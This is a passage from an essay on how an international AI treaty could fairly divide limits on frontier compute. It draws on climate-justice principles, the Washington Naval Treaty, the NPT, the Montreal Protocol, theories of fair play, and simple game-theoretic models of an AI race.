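Grandfathering means allotting future rights in proportion to what each party already has or uses. Under this rule, all three countries would halve their compute, leaving A with 40 units, B with 8 and C with 2. One argument for it is that companies built their data centres legally and people made plans that depended on them. Luc Bovens defended a limited form of grandfathering for emissions in 2011, drawing on John Locke's idea that people can gain a claim to an unowned resource by using it while leaving enough for others. Another argument is practical, since the country with the most compute might agree to these terms.

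Grandfathering gives a country the right to keep its head start, however it was gained. China has fewer advanced chips than it would have without American export controls, and a treaty based on present holdings would prolong that effect. A poor country with no data centres would receive no allowance under such a treaty.

The rule also rewards countries for racing to build before the treaty starts. If A expected a cap and raised its use from 80 units to 180, it would have 90% of all the compute in use. Its allotment would rise from 40 to 45, while B's would fall from 8 to 4 and C's from 2 to 1. Negotiators could prevent this by basing allotments on use at a date before the talks began, though they would have to agree on the date.

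A halfway rule takes the average of the two allotments.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Grandfathering | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Halfway | 22.5 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Equal shares per head | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The climate campaigner Aubrey Meyer proposed a gradual version, called contraction and convergence, in which countries start near their present emissions and move to equal shares by an agreed date. If the move took ten years, A would give up 3.5 units a year. Gradual change suits power stations, which last for decades, but it suits AI less well, because systems built in the third year could determine whether anyone can enforce the equal shares promised for the tenth.

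### Should countries be able to sell their shares?

When countries can trade their shares, the first allotment mainly determines who gets paid. Suppose that the three countries start with equal shares, and that A can make much better use of compute because it has the engineers and data centres. At a price of 2 per unit, A might buy 12 units from B and 23 from C. A would then have 40, B would have 8 and C would have 2, the same as under grandfathering, but A would have paid 24 to B and 46 to C.

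Caney accepts trading in emission permits. Trading keeps costs down because the permits go to those who would lose most without them. He also mentions auctioning permits to companies and spending the proceeds on things people are entitled to.

Between rivals, though, selling a permit also transfers power. B might refuse to sell A the permits it needs to stay ahead, and then C's 25 units would decide which of them led. If C sold them all to A, A would have 30 units to B's 20, and if it sold them all to B, B would have 45 to A's 5. A and B would both have strong reasons to bribe or threaten C. C's government might also sell too cheaply, or keep the money from its people.

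These problems do not rule out trading, but they call for limits on it. C could sell only to a common pool at a fixed price, so that neither rival gained by pressuring it. Permits could expire after a year, so that a bad sale did not bind C's next government. The treaty could cap what any one country may hold. With a cap of 20 units, C could sell 15 to A, and the three countries would have 20, 20 and 10.

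### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments combined several of these principles in climate policy and have never chosen just one. Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), which they adopted in 1992, commits them to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Responsibilities are common because climate change affects everyone, and differentiated because countries have contributed unequally to it and differ in their ability to deal with it.

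The preamble to the *Convention on Climate Change* notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past emissions, and that the share from developing countries is expected to grow as they meet their social and development needs. Article 3 says that the parties should fully consider developing countries that would otherwise bear a disproportionate burden.

The phrase left room for argument about who should do what. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, while the treaty only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) largely credits India for this distinction, which it pushed hard for with support from other developing countries.

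CADE, a project on digital policy, reports that two civil-society coalitions from Africa, Asia and Latin America have jointly called for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to apply the same principle to AI. According to Third World Network, the coalitions argue that an unequal world economy holds back digital infrastructure and skills in developing countries. They want global commitments to support locally led AI there.

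China's position is the main difficulty. Developing countries speak in the UN's AI talks as a bloc that includes China, as in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). A rule that divided countries into developed and developing could therefore give China, one of the world's two frontier AI powers, the same light duties as Ethiopia.

The same dispute arose over emissions. In 2006 China emitted 6,220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the United States 5,801 million, but Caney points out that this was 4.7 tonnes per person in China and 19.3 in the United States. He thinks it would be wrong to keep China from a decent standard of living because it has more people. His argument works for emissions, which come from millions of homes, farms and factories, but not for a runaway AI system, which would be just as dangerous whether its makers lived in a country of five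 million people or 1.4 billion.

An AI treaty could still use the principle if it grouped countries by what they build. The United States and China would then share the duty to restrain frontier development, and China's lower average income could reduce its share of the cost.

### Where the climate analogy fails

A country's past use of compute is a poor basis for setting its share of the burden. Past carbon emissions are still doing harm because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for decades or longer, but most of the danger from AI comes from systems that companies have yet to build. Although a model trained in 2022 contributed knowledge to later ones, its maker can usually switch it off. If a country caught up with its rival and did half of next year's frontier training, it should bear half of the burden, however little training it had done before.

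Shue gives a second reason for counting past emissions, and Caney adopts it. The atmosphere can safely absorb only so much, so whatever one country has used is no longer available to others. In Caney's example, someone who may emit 100 units over ten years but emits 150 has no allowance left, and should also help pay for the harm done by the extra 50. Compute does not run out in this way, because one country's training runs last year do not reduce another country's allowance next year. If a treaty banned systems above a certain level of ability, a country that reached that level first would not stop others from reaching it too.

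People also need energy in a way they do not need compute. Caney notes that hospitals and schools use power for heat, light and equipment, which supports his view that the poor have a stronger claim to emit. Nobody's survival depends on their own country training a frontier model. A clinic in C may need software that diagnoses tuberculosis, but A or B could supply it. Shue's guaranteed minimum therefore supports a claim to useful AI, and to enough compute to run it, more than a claim to training permits.

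A country that relies on foreign suppliers for AI can face higher prices or be cut off. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that poorer states may become permanently dependent on AI from abroad, including systems trained on their own national data. C therefore has good reason to want the treaty to guarantee its access, and to want some AI capacity of its own.

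This is easier if the cap covers only frontier training. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) argues that agreements to slow AI everywhere are likely to fail, partly because countries need to adopt it at different speeds. With a narrower cap, C could decide how quickly to bring AI into its clinics.

The climate analogy is weakest on the question of who holds the permits. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so dividing a fixed total differently does not change the danger. Dividing compute differently could change it, because a dangerous system may require a large amount of compute in one place.

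Suppose 12 units are enough to train such a system. Grandfathering would let only A do it, equal shares would let both B and C do it, and the halfway rule would let all three. The compromise that looks fairest to many people would then create the most places where something could go wrong. If a dangerous system needed 30 units instead, A could build one under grandfathering, but nobody could under the other two rules without pooling or trading permits.

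Having fewer countries with advanced AI is not always safer. A country that alone could build the most powerful systems might use them to dominate the others, and outsiders could not easily check its work. Negotiators still have to consider how dangerous each division of the burden would be before they consider whether it is fair, which climate negotiators never had to do with emission permits.

### Principles that survive the comparison

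The principle that those who cause a problem should pay for it is stronger for AI than for climate change, provided it applies to future activity. Caney identifies three things the principle cannot cover in climate policy: emissions by people now dead, warming that humans did not cause, and emissions that poor people need. None of these has a close equivalent in AI. The companies that train frontier models still exist, are responsible for the risk, and have the money to pay. They could pay a levy on each large training run, with a higher rate for more dangerous ones. The levy would also pay for inspections, since the data centres that need inspecting are theirs.

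Ability to pay should then determine who bears the costs that a levy fails to cover. It also justifies exempting the poorest countries. The principle that those who benefit from AI should pay adds little, except as a reason to charge investors as well as developers.

Neither principle for allotting permits is fully workable. Allotting them equally per head would spread training compute among countries that do not need it, possibly at some risk to everyone, though equal shares per head remain a reasonable way to divide money. Grandfathering could serve at most as a short transition to give A time to close data centres in an orderly way, and the treaty would have to set the baseline at a date before anyone had started building in anticipation of it.

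An auction could combine these ideas. At a price of 4 each, the 50 permits would raise 200. Running the treaty would take 100, and the other 100 would go to the three populations in equal amounts per person. If A bought 40 permits, B 8 and C 2, the results would be as follows.

- A would pay 160 and receive 10, for a net cost of 150.
- B would pay 32 and receive 40, for a net gain of 8.
- C would pay 8 and receive 50, for a net gain of 42.

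A would pay for the danger it created, and the poorest country would gain most. But B would still have only a fifth of A's compute, and a gain of 8 would not make it safer from A. B could reasonably turn down the money and demand the same compute ceiling for both rivals. Writers on climate justice have had little reason to consider this problem, because emission permits rarely decide which of two countries could defeat the other.

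## Agreements that fix an unequal position

Governments have signed treaties that left them behind a rival, much as the auction would leave B behind A. Japan agreed in 1922 to keep a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain, but later left the treaty. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons under a treaty that lets five others keep theirs, though India never joined. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer favoured poorer countries, and every country has ratified it.

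### Japan's navy and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Washington Naval Treaty. It set long-term limits on capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that decided sea battles. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. All five abandoned their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years.

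The exceptions took hard bargaining. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had listed for scrapping. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, reports that, as a compromise, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more old ships, the Americans finished two nearly complete battleships, and the British could build two new ones.

Japan's navy had asked for 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70 per cent, which was below that threshold, and 1.67 times as strong at 60 per cent, which was above it. The planners therefore thought that a small change in the ratio could decide a war.

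Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent anyway. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet and reduce the threat it posed to Japan. The alternative was a building race against a much richer country. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's economy at 18 per cent of the American one when the talks began, and its capital ships at 55 per cent of the American number. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Because both had other oceans to defend, a fleet three-fifths the size of either of theirs could still make Japan the strongest naval power in its own waters.

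Many Japanese officers still hated the ratio. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, thought a sovereign nation had a right to equal arms, whatever it chose to build. Western governments had rejected Japan's proposal to put racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919, and the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. To people who remembered those decisions, 5:5:3 looked like another way of ranking Japan below the Western powers. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in 1930 after he accepted further limits.

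In 1934 Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the leading navies. The Americans and British refused because they had more seas to defend, so equal fleets would have given Japan a large advantage in East Asia. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended two years later.

Scholars disagree about how much the perceived unfairness caused the withdrawal. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) describes how navy officers who resented the ratio pushed out those who had accepted it. Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), gives more weight to the navy's strategic goal of building a fleet that could keep the United States out while Japan expanded in Asia. Steven Ward argues in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) that many Japanese came to believe the Western powers would never accept them as equals, and that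 this belief strengthened hardliners against moderates.

Resentment alone is a poor explanation for Japan's decision to give up the treaty, because the ratio was just as unequal when Japan signed in 1922. By 1934 the Japanese army had seized Manchuria, and a government with plans for China would have disliked any limit on its fleet. But strategy alone doesn't explain the decision either, because the treaty also restrained the United States, which could outbuild Japan, and so gave Japan a better ratio than it could expect from an open race. In 1941 Japan's naval staff expected its fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength to about 30 per cent by 1944.

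### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty grandfathers in their status with no later adjustment, so no other country can ever qualify.

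Each group makes promises to the other. Under Article I, the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the rest may not acquire them. Article IV recognises every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

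These promises are not equally firm. Countries without the bomb must comply with Article II from the day they join, and inspectors check their nuclear material. Article VI requires negotiation in good faith but has no deadline or inspections.

India refused to join. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the 1998 tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He asked why Indian weapons should be dangerous if those of the five nuclear powers made the world safer. He wanted either disarmament for everyone or "equal and legitimate security for all", and listed Indian proposals going back to 1954 that the nuclear powers had mostly turned down.

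Singh objected above all to the NPT members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions when its initial 25-year term ended. He thought this made the inequality permanent. He said India could have settled for having the option of nuclear weapons, without openly arming itself, as long as nobody had formally legitimised the five arsenals.

His case also depended on geography. He pointed out that American allies in Europe and Asia were protected by another country's nuclear weapons, while India had no such protection, had lost a war to China in 1962, and accused China of helping Pakistan build a bomb. These security concerns make it hard to tell how much India acted on principle. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal called the talk of nuclear apartheid an excuse, arguing that India was militarily safer in 1998 than ten years before and had long called nuclear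 deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that they needed the weapons for security, and to a widespread public wish for international recognition. That wish resembles the Japanese complaint, since people can want recognition as equals even if it makes them no safer.

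The usual defence of the NPT is that countries without nuclear weapons gain security from it too. Two neighbours that could both build a bomb may each prefer to be the only one that has it, but each would rather neither had it than both. If both join the treaty, each gets a promise from the other not to build one, backed by inspections. Argentina and Brazil, which had both worked on nuclear technology with possible military uses, joined in the 1990s. Ireland had no bomb and no plan for one, yet it sponsored the 1961 United Nations resolution that led to the treaty. Graham and Shaw (1998) report that the belief that more nuclear-armed states would make the world less secure contributed to the treaty's extension in 1995. Thomas Graham had led the American effort to obtain that extension, but the many governments that supported it also had their own security against neighbours to consider.

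This was a good reason for Brazil to join, but a weak one for India. Of India's two main rivals, China was among the five and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty, so India would have given up the bomb without getting the same promise from either.

The defence also doesn't give the five a right to keep their weapons for ever. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, which is a large reduction but not disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Some analysts think that Article VI hardly matters, because countries seek the bomb out of fear of their neighbours or for prestige. Mikhail Troitskiy, writing in the PIN Network's *PIN•Points* (2013), disagrees. He notes that a conference reviewing the NPT gained momentum in 2010 just after the two powers signed New START, and that several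 countries' weapons programmes surged while substantive talks between Washington and Moscow were stalled. The timing fits his view but doesn't prove it. His better point is that as long as the two largest powers call nuclear weapons indispensable, another government can easily say the same.

### The ozone treaty's ten extra years

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries had to hold their CFC use at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years longer.

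China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, and that poor ones would have to buy substitutes from the same companies that had profited from CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with 160 million dollars for three years, plus another 80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Seven industrial and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

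Developing countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010, and a UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover by about 2040. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists detected emissions of a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

Fairness doesn't fully explain why China and India, the two largest developing countries, joined. A handful of companies made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so China and India faced a threat as well as an offer. Still, both joined only after the terms improved, which suggests that the money mattered.

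### Does fairness make agreements last?

Three treaties are too few to support a general rule. The best statistical evidence comes from civil wars. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (2011), Druckman and Albin studied 16 peace agreements reached between 1980 and 1996. Coders read each agreement and scored four principles (equality, proportionality, compensation and need) from 0 to 2 by how central each was to the main terms. The researchers compared these scores with an existing three-point rating of how well the parties had carried out the agreement.

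Only equality correlated strongly with success, at 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other three principles had correlations between 0.10 and 0.16. The average equality score was 0.67 for failed agreements, 1.33 for partial successes and 1.87 for full successes.

These averages leave out Rwanda, as most of the study's analysis does. Rwanda's agreement scored high on justice but collapsed into genocide, and Druckman and Albin judged that the president had signed it under pressure and without meaning it. Including Rwanda leaves the correlation for equality at 0.76 but lowers the correlation for justice as a whole. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the result less informative about an AI treaty that one side signs under pressure.

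The study has other limits. The coders measured principles in the texts, not whether anyone thought the terms were fair, so the finding concerns perceived fairness only indirectly. The difficulty of the conflict, judged by factors such as hostile neighbours and the number of soldiers, predicted the outcome better than justice as a whole did. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between justice and success fell from 0.56 to 0.46, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance with only 15 cases.

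Later studies reached similar conclusions. Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, found that agreements based on equality lasted longer whether or not the parties were equally powerful, and that agreements reached through fair procedures tended to have equal terms. Druckman and Wagner, in *Justice matters*, extended the research to fifty agreements and again linked fair procedures and fair terms to lasting peace. But these studies covered civil wars, whose parties usually have to live in one state afterwards, so the findings may not apply to rival nuclear powers.

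Most research on treaties between states doesn't measure whether the agreements last. Albin's summary for the PIN Network, for example, covers about 60 negotiations on trade, arms control and the environment, and rates them by how much the parties agreed on, how quickly, and how good the agreement was. Fair procedure, such as giving each side a hearing and not forcing terms on anyone, was associated with better results in environmental talks among many countries. In arms control, it helped in talks between two countries, but in larger talks it was associated with fewer issues being settled, possibly because wider participation gave spoilers more chances to obstruct.

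A freeze on frontier AI would probably begin with two countries, so the result for two-party arms control is the closest match. That result is fragile because it largely depends on five of the ten two-party cases in the underlying study, Albin and Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014).

Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, has approached the question through case studies. *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), which he edited with Carmen Wunderlich, identifies disputes about justice as among the main forces that change arms control rules. His earlier *Justice and Peace: Good Things Do Not Always Go Together* (2010) warns that such disputes can also cause conflict, because the two sides may sincerely disagree about what justice requires. The naval talks of 1934 fit that description, since one side demanded equal fleets and the other equal security.

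This research makes it plausible that unequal terms are harder to keep, though those in the Washington treaty lasted more than fourteen years.

### When staying behind can be fair

Defenders of these treaties have relied on five conditions. The stronger party accepts a duty in return, and the inequality has a time limit. The weaker party receives compensation, has an open route to equal status, and has a reason it can accept for agreeing.

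| Condition | Washington Naval Treaty | NPT | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the stronger party | Scrap ships, stop building, leave Pacific bases as they are | Negotiate disarmament, with no date | Cut first and pay |
| Time limit | End of 1936 at the earliest | 25 years, then none | Ten years' grace |
| Compensation | None in money | Help with civil nuclear energy | Multilateral Fund |
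| Route to equal status | None | Only if the five disarm | The same duties in the end |
| Reason the weaker side can accept | Avoids a race it would lose | Neighbours also go without | Protects everyone at a cost others share |

An obligation on the stronger party is worth little to the weaker one unless it has a deadline or can be verified. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States scrapped warships that Japanese officers could count. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, so after fifty years non-nuclear states can still be told that talks are continuing. A time limit helps the weaker side only if that side also has a say in what happens when the limit expires.

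Compensation works best for costs that money can cover. The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory in India to change its equipment, but no payment would have made India safe from China. A route to equal status matters most to a rising country. Japan had no such route, and by 1934 it no longer wanted to negotiate a better naval ratio.

The only condition that every fair agreement must meet is that the weaker party has a reason to accept it beyond fear of what the stronger party will do if it refuses. If fear were enough, any surrender would qualify. One test is whether the stronger party would accept the same terms if it were behind. Ireland's support for the NPT passes easily, because Ireland wanted a world with fewer nuclear weapons and did not want to be one of the states allowed to keep them. The Washington ratio does less well, because it is hard to believe that the Americans would have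 accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of Japan's, even though they could point to their two coasts as a reason for needing a larger one.

The other conditions can partly make up for each other. A short inequality may need no compensation, and a long one may be acceptable if the stronger side gives up a great deal. But if an inequality affects a country's ability to defend itself and has no end date or route to equality, money is unlikely to make it fair.

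### A freeze of frontier AI

Suppose the best American AI system is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the two countries agree that neither will train a system more capable than its current best. Muhammad Amir, a PhD researcher in international relations at Deakin University, asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that neither rival would trust the other enough for a pause to work. Even if they did trust each other, China might object to terms that kept its best system behind the American one.

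The United States would accept a real duty under a freeze, because it would have to stop too. But the naval treaty saved money for everyone who signed it, since battleships earn no revenue. An AI freeze would instead let American companies keep selling the world's best AI, with a guarantee that no Chinese company would overtake them. China could therefore fairly ask for more than an equal promise to stop, such as shared safety research or a ban on using AI against its nuclear forces.

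The standard defence of the NPT is that a non-nuclear state gains because its neighbours also go without the bomb. That defence would not help much here either, because the freeze would leave the advantage with China's main rival. China's position would be closer to India's than to Brazil's. China would still have a reason to sign if the freeze greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, but it would then ask why the same safety required a permanent American lead.

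A common ceiling at the present American level would answer that question better, because China could catch up. Japan asked for a common ceiling in 1934, and the United States could give China the reply it gave then, that equal limits do not produce equal security. That reply would have some force if, for example, China could turn the same AI into more weapons because it has more factories. But this would be a better reason to limit those weapons than to keep a permanent gap in AI. A common ceiling also lets a second country reach the most dangerous level permitted, so it is acceptable only if that level is safe enough for both.

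**Private companies hold the lead.** Governments owned the ships they agreed to scrap in 1922, but AI companies own their models, and their employees hold much of the relevant knowledge. A government can force a company to stop. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, which the company could do only by switching them off for everyone. Making a company share its methods with a foreign rival is harder. If a treaty promised China safety techniques that belonged to American companies, the US government would have to buy the techniques or pass a law requiring the companies to share them. The Multilateral Fund is a partial precedent, since it has paid for private factories to convert.

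A lead in AI can also shrink or grow while the treaty's limits stay the same. Suppose the freeze lasts two years and bans new frontier training but allows research into better methods. If the leader's stronger models make its researchers 25 per cent faster, they do work in 24 months that would take the follower 30, and the lead grows from 6 months to 12 by the time training resumes. If instead the follower learns from the leader's released models and catches up by a week every month, the lead disappears in about two years. Battleships were simpler because navies could not use existing ships to design new ones faster.

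After the Washington treaty of 1922, the navies competed in cruisers, whose total tonnage it did not limit, until the London treaty of 1930 restricted those as well. A cap on training compute could similarly move competition into algorithms. The two countries could test each other's best systems every few months and require the leader to share more, or wait longer, if the gap widened. But the follower might then hide its strongest system to look further behind.

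Outside the two countries, some people already fear a repeat of the nuclear division. *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports concern that global AI rules could create a two-tier world. In the article, William May of the risk managers' association GARP acknowledges that countries may be tempted to use safety standards to slow their competitors. A leading country can weaken that suspicion by agreeing to a date when its advantage ends.

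The rule for renewal would matter as much as the expiry date. A majority of NPT members could extend the treaty for everyone, and did so in 1995. China would have good reason to insist that an unequal AI freeze continue only with its consent. The United States could object that the danger might be just as great when the term ran out. Replacing the unequal limits with a common ceiling on that date could meet both concerns, because it would end the American advantage while still restraining both countries.

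## Restraint when the rival may not follow

Even if Washington and Beijing both thought the terms of a freeze were fair, each would have to hold back before it could be sure the other was doing the same. A country that stops training while its rival secretly carries on could lose its lead, or fall too far behind to recover. Its obligations in that position depend on the moral rules for shared efforts, how dangerous the race is, and how much it would actually lose by slowing alone.

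### Fair play

Suppose ten fishing villages agree not to fish a bay each spring so that the fish can breed. A village that fishes there anyway and enjoys the larger summer catch takes advantage of the other nine. It breaks a principle that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). When people restrict their liberty under shared rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls added that the arrangement must be just and that a person must have accepted its benefits voluntarily.

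A government that signed an AI treaty and then ran a hidden training programme would clearly violate this principle. It is less clear what a government owes if it never signed. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot put others in their debt by handing them benefits. He imagined neighbours who take turns running a public address system with music and stories. He thought that someone who has enjoyed it from her window for months does not owe them a day of her own time. A country likewise receives safety from an AI catastrophe whether it asked for it or not.

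George Klosko, in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), replied that acceptance doesn't matter when the benefit is something everyone needs, such as national defence. He still required that the benefit be worth the burdens of the scheme and that those burdens be shared fairly. Protection from catastrophe fits Klosko's argument better than Nozick's. But China could answer that a scheme that kept it permanently behind would not share the burdens fairly.

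Fair play also applies only where there is a shared scheme. When Anthropic postponed its training run, Chinese companies were not obliged to postpone theirs, because they had not joined any common set of rules with it. Unilateral restraint may be wise or admirable, but a rival that ignores it is not yet a free rider.

### Going first

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that without a power to enforce an agreement, whoever keeps it first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because nothing ensures that the other side will keep it afterwards.

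Hobbes put two limits on this excuse for not performing. First, a party may back out only because of a reason for fear that arose after the agreement, since a fear it already had when it promised does not excuse it from performing. The United States could not sign an AI treaty and then back out by citing its long-standing distrust of China. Second, a party loses the excuse once the other side has performed, so if China verifiably stopped first, the United States would have to stop too.

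A country can sometimes reduce the danger of going first by choosing a step that would do it little harm if its rival did not follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The Soviet Union did not reciprocate when President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. It signed a convention banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme. The deception was serious, but it did little harm to American security, because the United States had nuclear weapons and had seen little military use for biological ones. Nixon's decision was therefore defensible despite the Soviet cheating, but a similar decision about AI would be defensible only if the country could survive being cheated,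 which depends on the size of its lead.

### Taking up the slack

A related debate concerns people who have already done their part. In one example, two children are drowning, and two adults nearby could each easily save one. One adult walks away. Most people think the other adult, after saving one child, should go back for the second.

David Miller resists drawing a general rule from such cases. In "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011), he argues that justice requires each party to do its fair share, and that those who default remain responsible for the shortfall. Others may have humane reasons to do more, but nobody can demand it of them as a matter of justice. Anja Karnein answers in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014) that fairness is a matter between the two adults, so the second child's claim to be rescued is just as strong after one of them leaves. The adult left to make both rescues can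 complain about the one who walked away, but cannot use that unfairness as an excuse for abandoning the second child. Zofia Stemplowska, in "Doing More Than One's Fair Share" (2016), also rejects the idea that justice can never require more than a fair share.

Karnein's view is more convincing where money or research can make up for a rival's failure to do its share. Suppose the United States and China agree to spend 100 million dollars on safety research, 60 million from the United States and 40 million from China, and China then refuses to pay. The United States should pay the full 100 million if it can, because a catastrophe would kill people in countries that had no part in the dispute. It should then seek repayment of 40 million from China.

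Restraint is different because, if China trains a dangerous system, the United States cannot remove the danger by restraining itself further. Extra restraint might be a great sacrifice that protects nobody, and Karnein's argument does not require useless sacrifices.

But even Nagel accepts a duty not to endanger foreigners, and a country still has that duty when its rival ignores it. A government could excuse its own racing only by showing that the racing adds nothing to the danger, or that stopping would expose its people to something worse.

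### When fear of the rival is the only reason to race

Two equally strong countries each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow, each gets 3 points. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But if at least one races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p* and leaves both at −10 instead.

Racing against a rival that slows is therefore worth

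4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

Slowing together is worth 3, so neither country gains by breaking away if *p* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. But if the rival is racing, racing is worth 1 − 11*p* and slowing is worth −10*p*, so racing is better at any risk below 100 per cent.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |
| Race while the rival slows | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow while the rival races | −0.5 | −2 |
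| Both race | 0.45 | −1.2 |

At 5 per cent the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had slowed. Even a firm guarantee that the rival will slow would not help, since a country gains most from racing when its rival slows. At 20 per cent they are in an assurance game. Each wants to slow if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race.

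How much trust would that take? If *q* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *p*) / 13*p*.

With a 10 per cent risk, a country needs to be at least 69 per cent confident that its rival will follow before it should hold back. With a 20 per cent risk, 31 per cent is enough. The greater the risk, the less trust a government needs to justify restraint.

This changes what a government can say in its own defence. In the prisoner's dilemma, it races because it would gain, even at the expense of a rival that kept its word. In the assurance game, the only self-interested reason to race is fear that the other side will. Fear can be a good excuse, but a government that relies on it should try to remove the causes of that fear. It should say publicly that it would slow down if its rival did, and accept inspections so that the rival can believe it. If it refuses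 inspections, it adds to the mistrust it uses to justify racing.

A country that holds back should also share its evidence of the danger with its rival. If one country puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, the second will race even if it trusts the first completely.

The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that the risk is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two. Against a racing rival, racing is now worth −2.3 and slowing −2, so a selfish country should slow even if it must do so alone. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often see the real race this way. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". However dangerous the race is, though, a selfish country has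 reason to slow alone only if the danger added by its own racing outweighs what it can hope to gain.

### A model of unequal rivals

Roussel and colleagues ask when two unequal states would pause for selfish reasons. In their model, a Frontrunner and a Laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A pause is temporary, and one side still eventually reaches superintelligence, but safely. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a victory won by racing has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

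A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A loss of control does both states a harm of *C*, which can exceed 1 because losing control might be much worse than winning is good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the same work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts a nuclear warhead, which mainly harms the enemy, with an uncontrolled superintelligence, which would also threaten its maker.

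Let Δ be the Frontrunner's lead in capability and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states choose the same policy, the Frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

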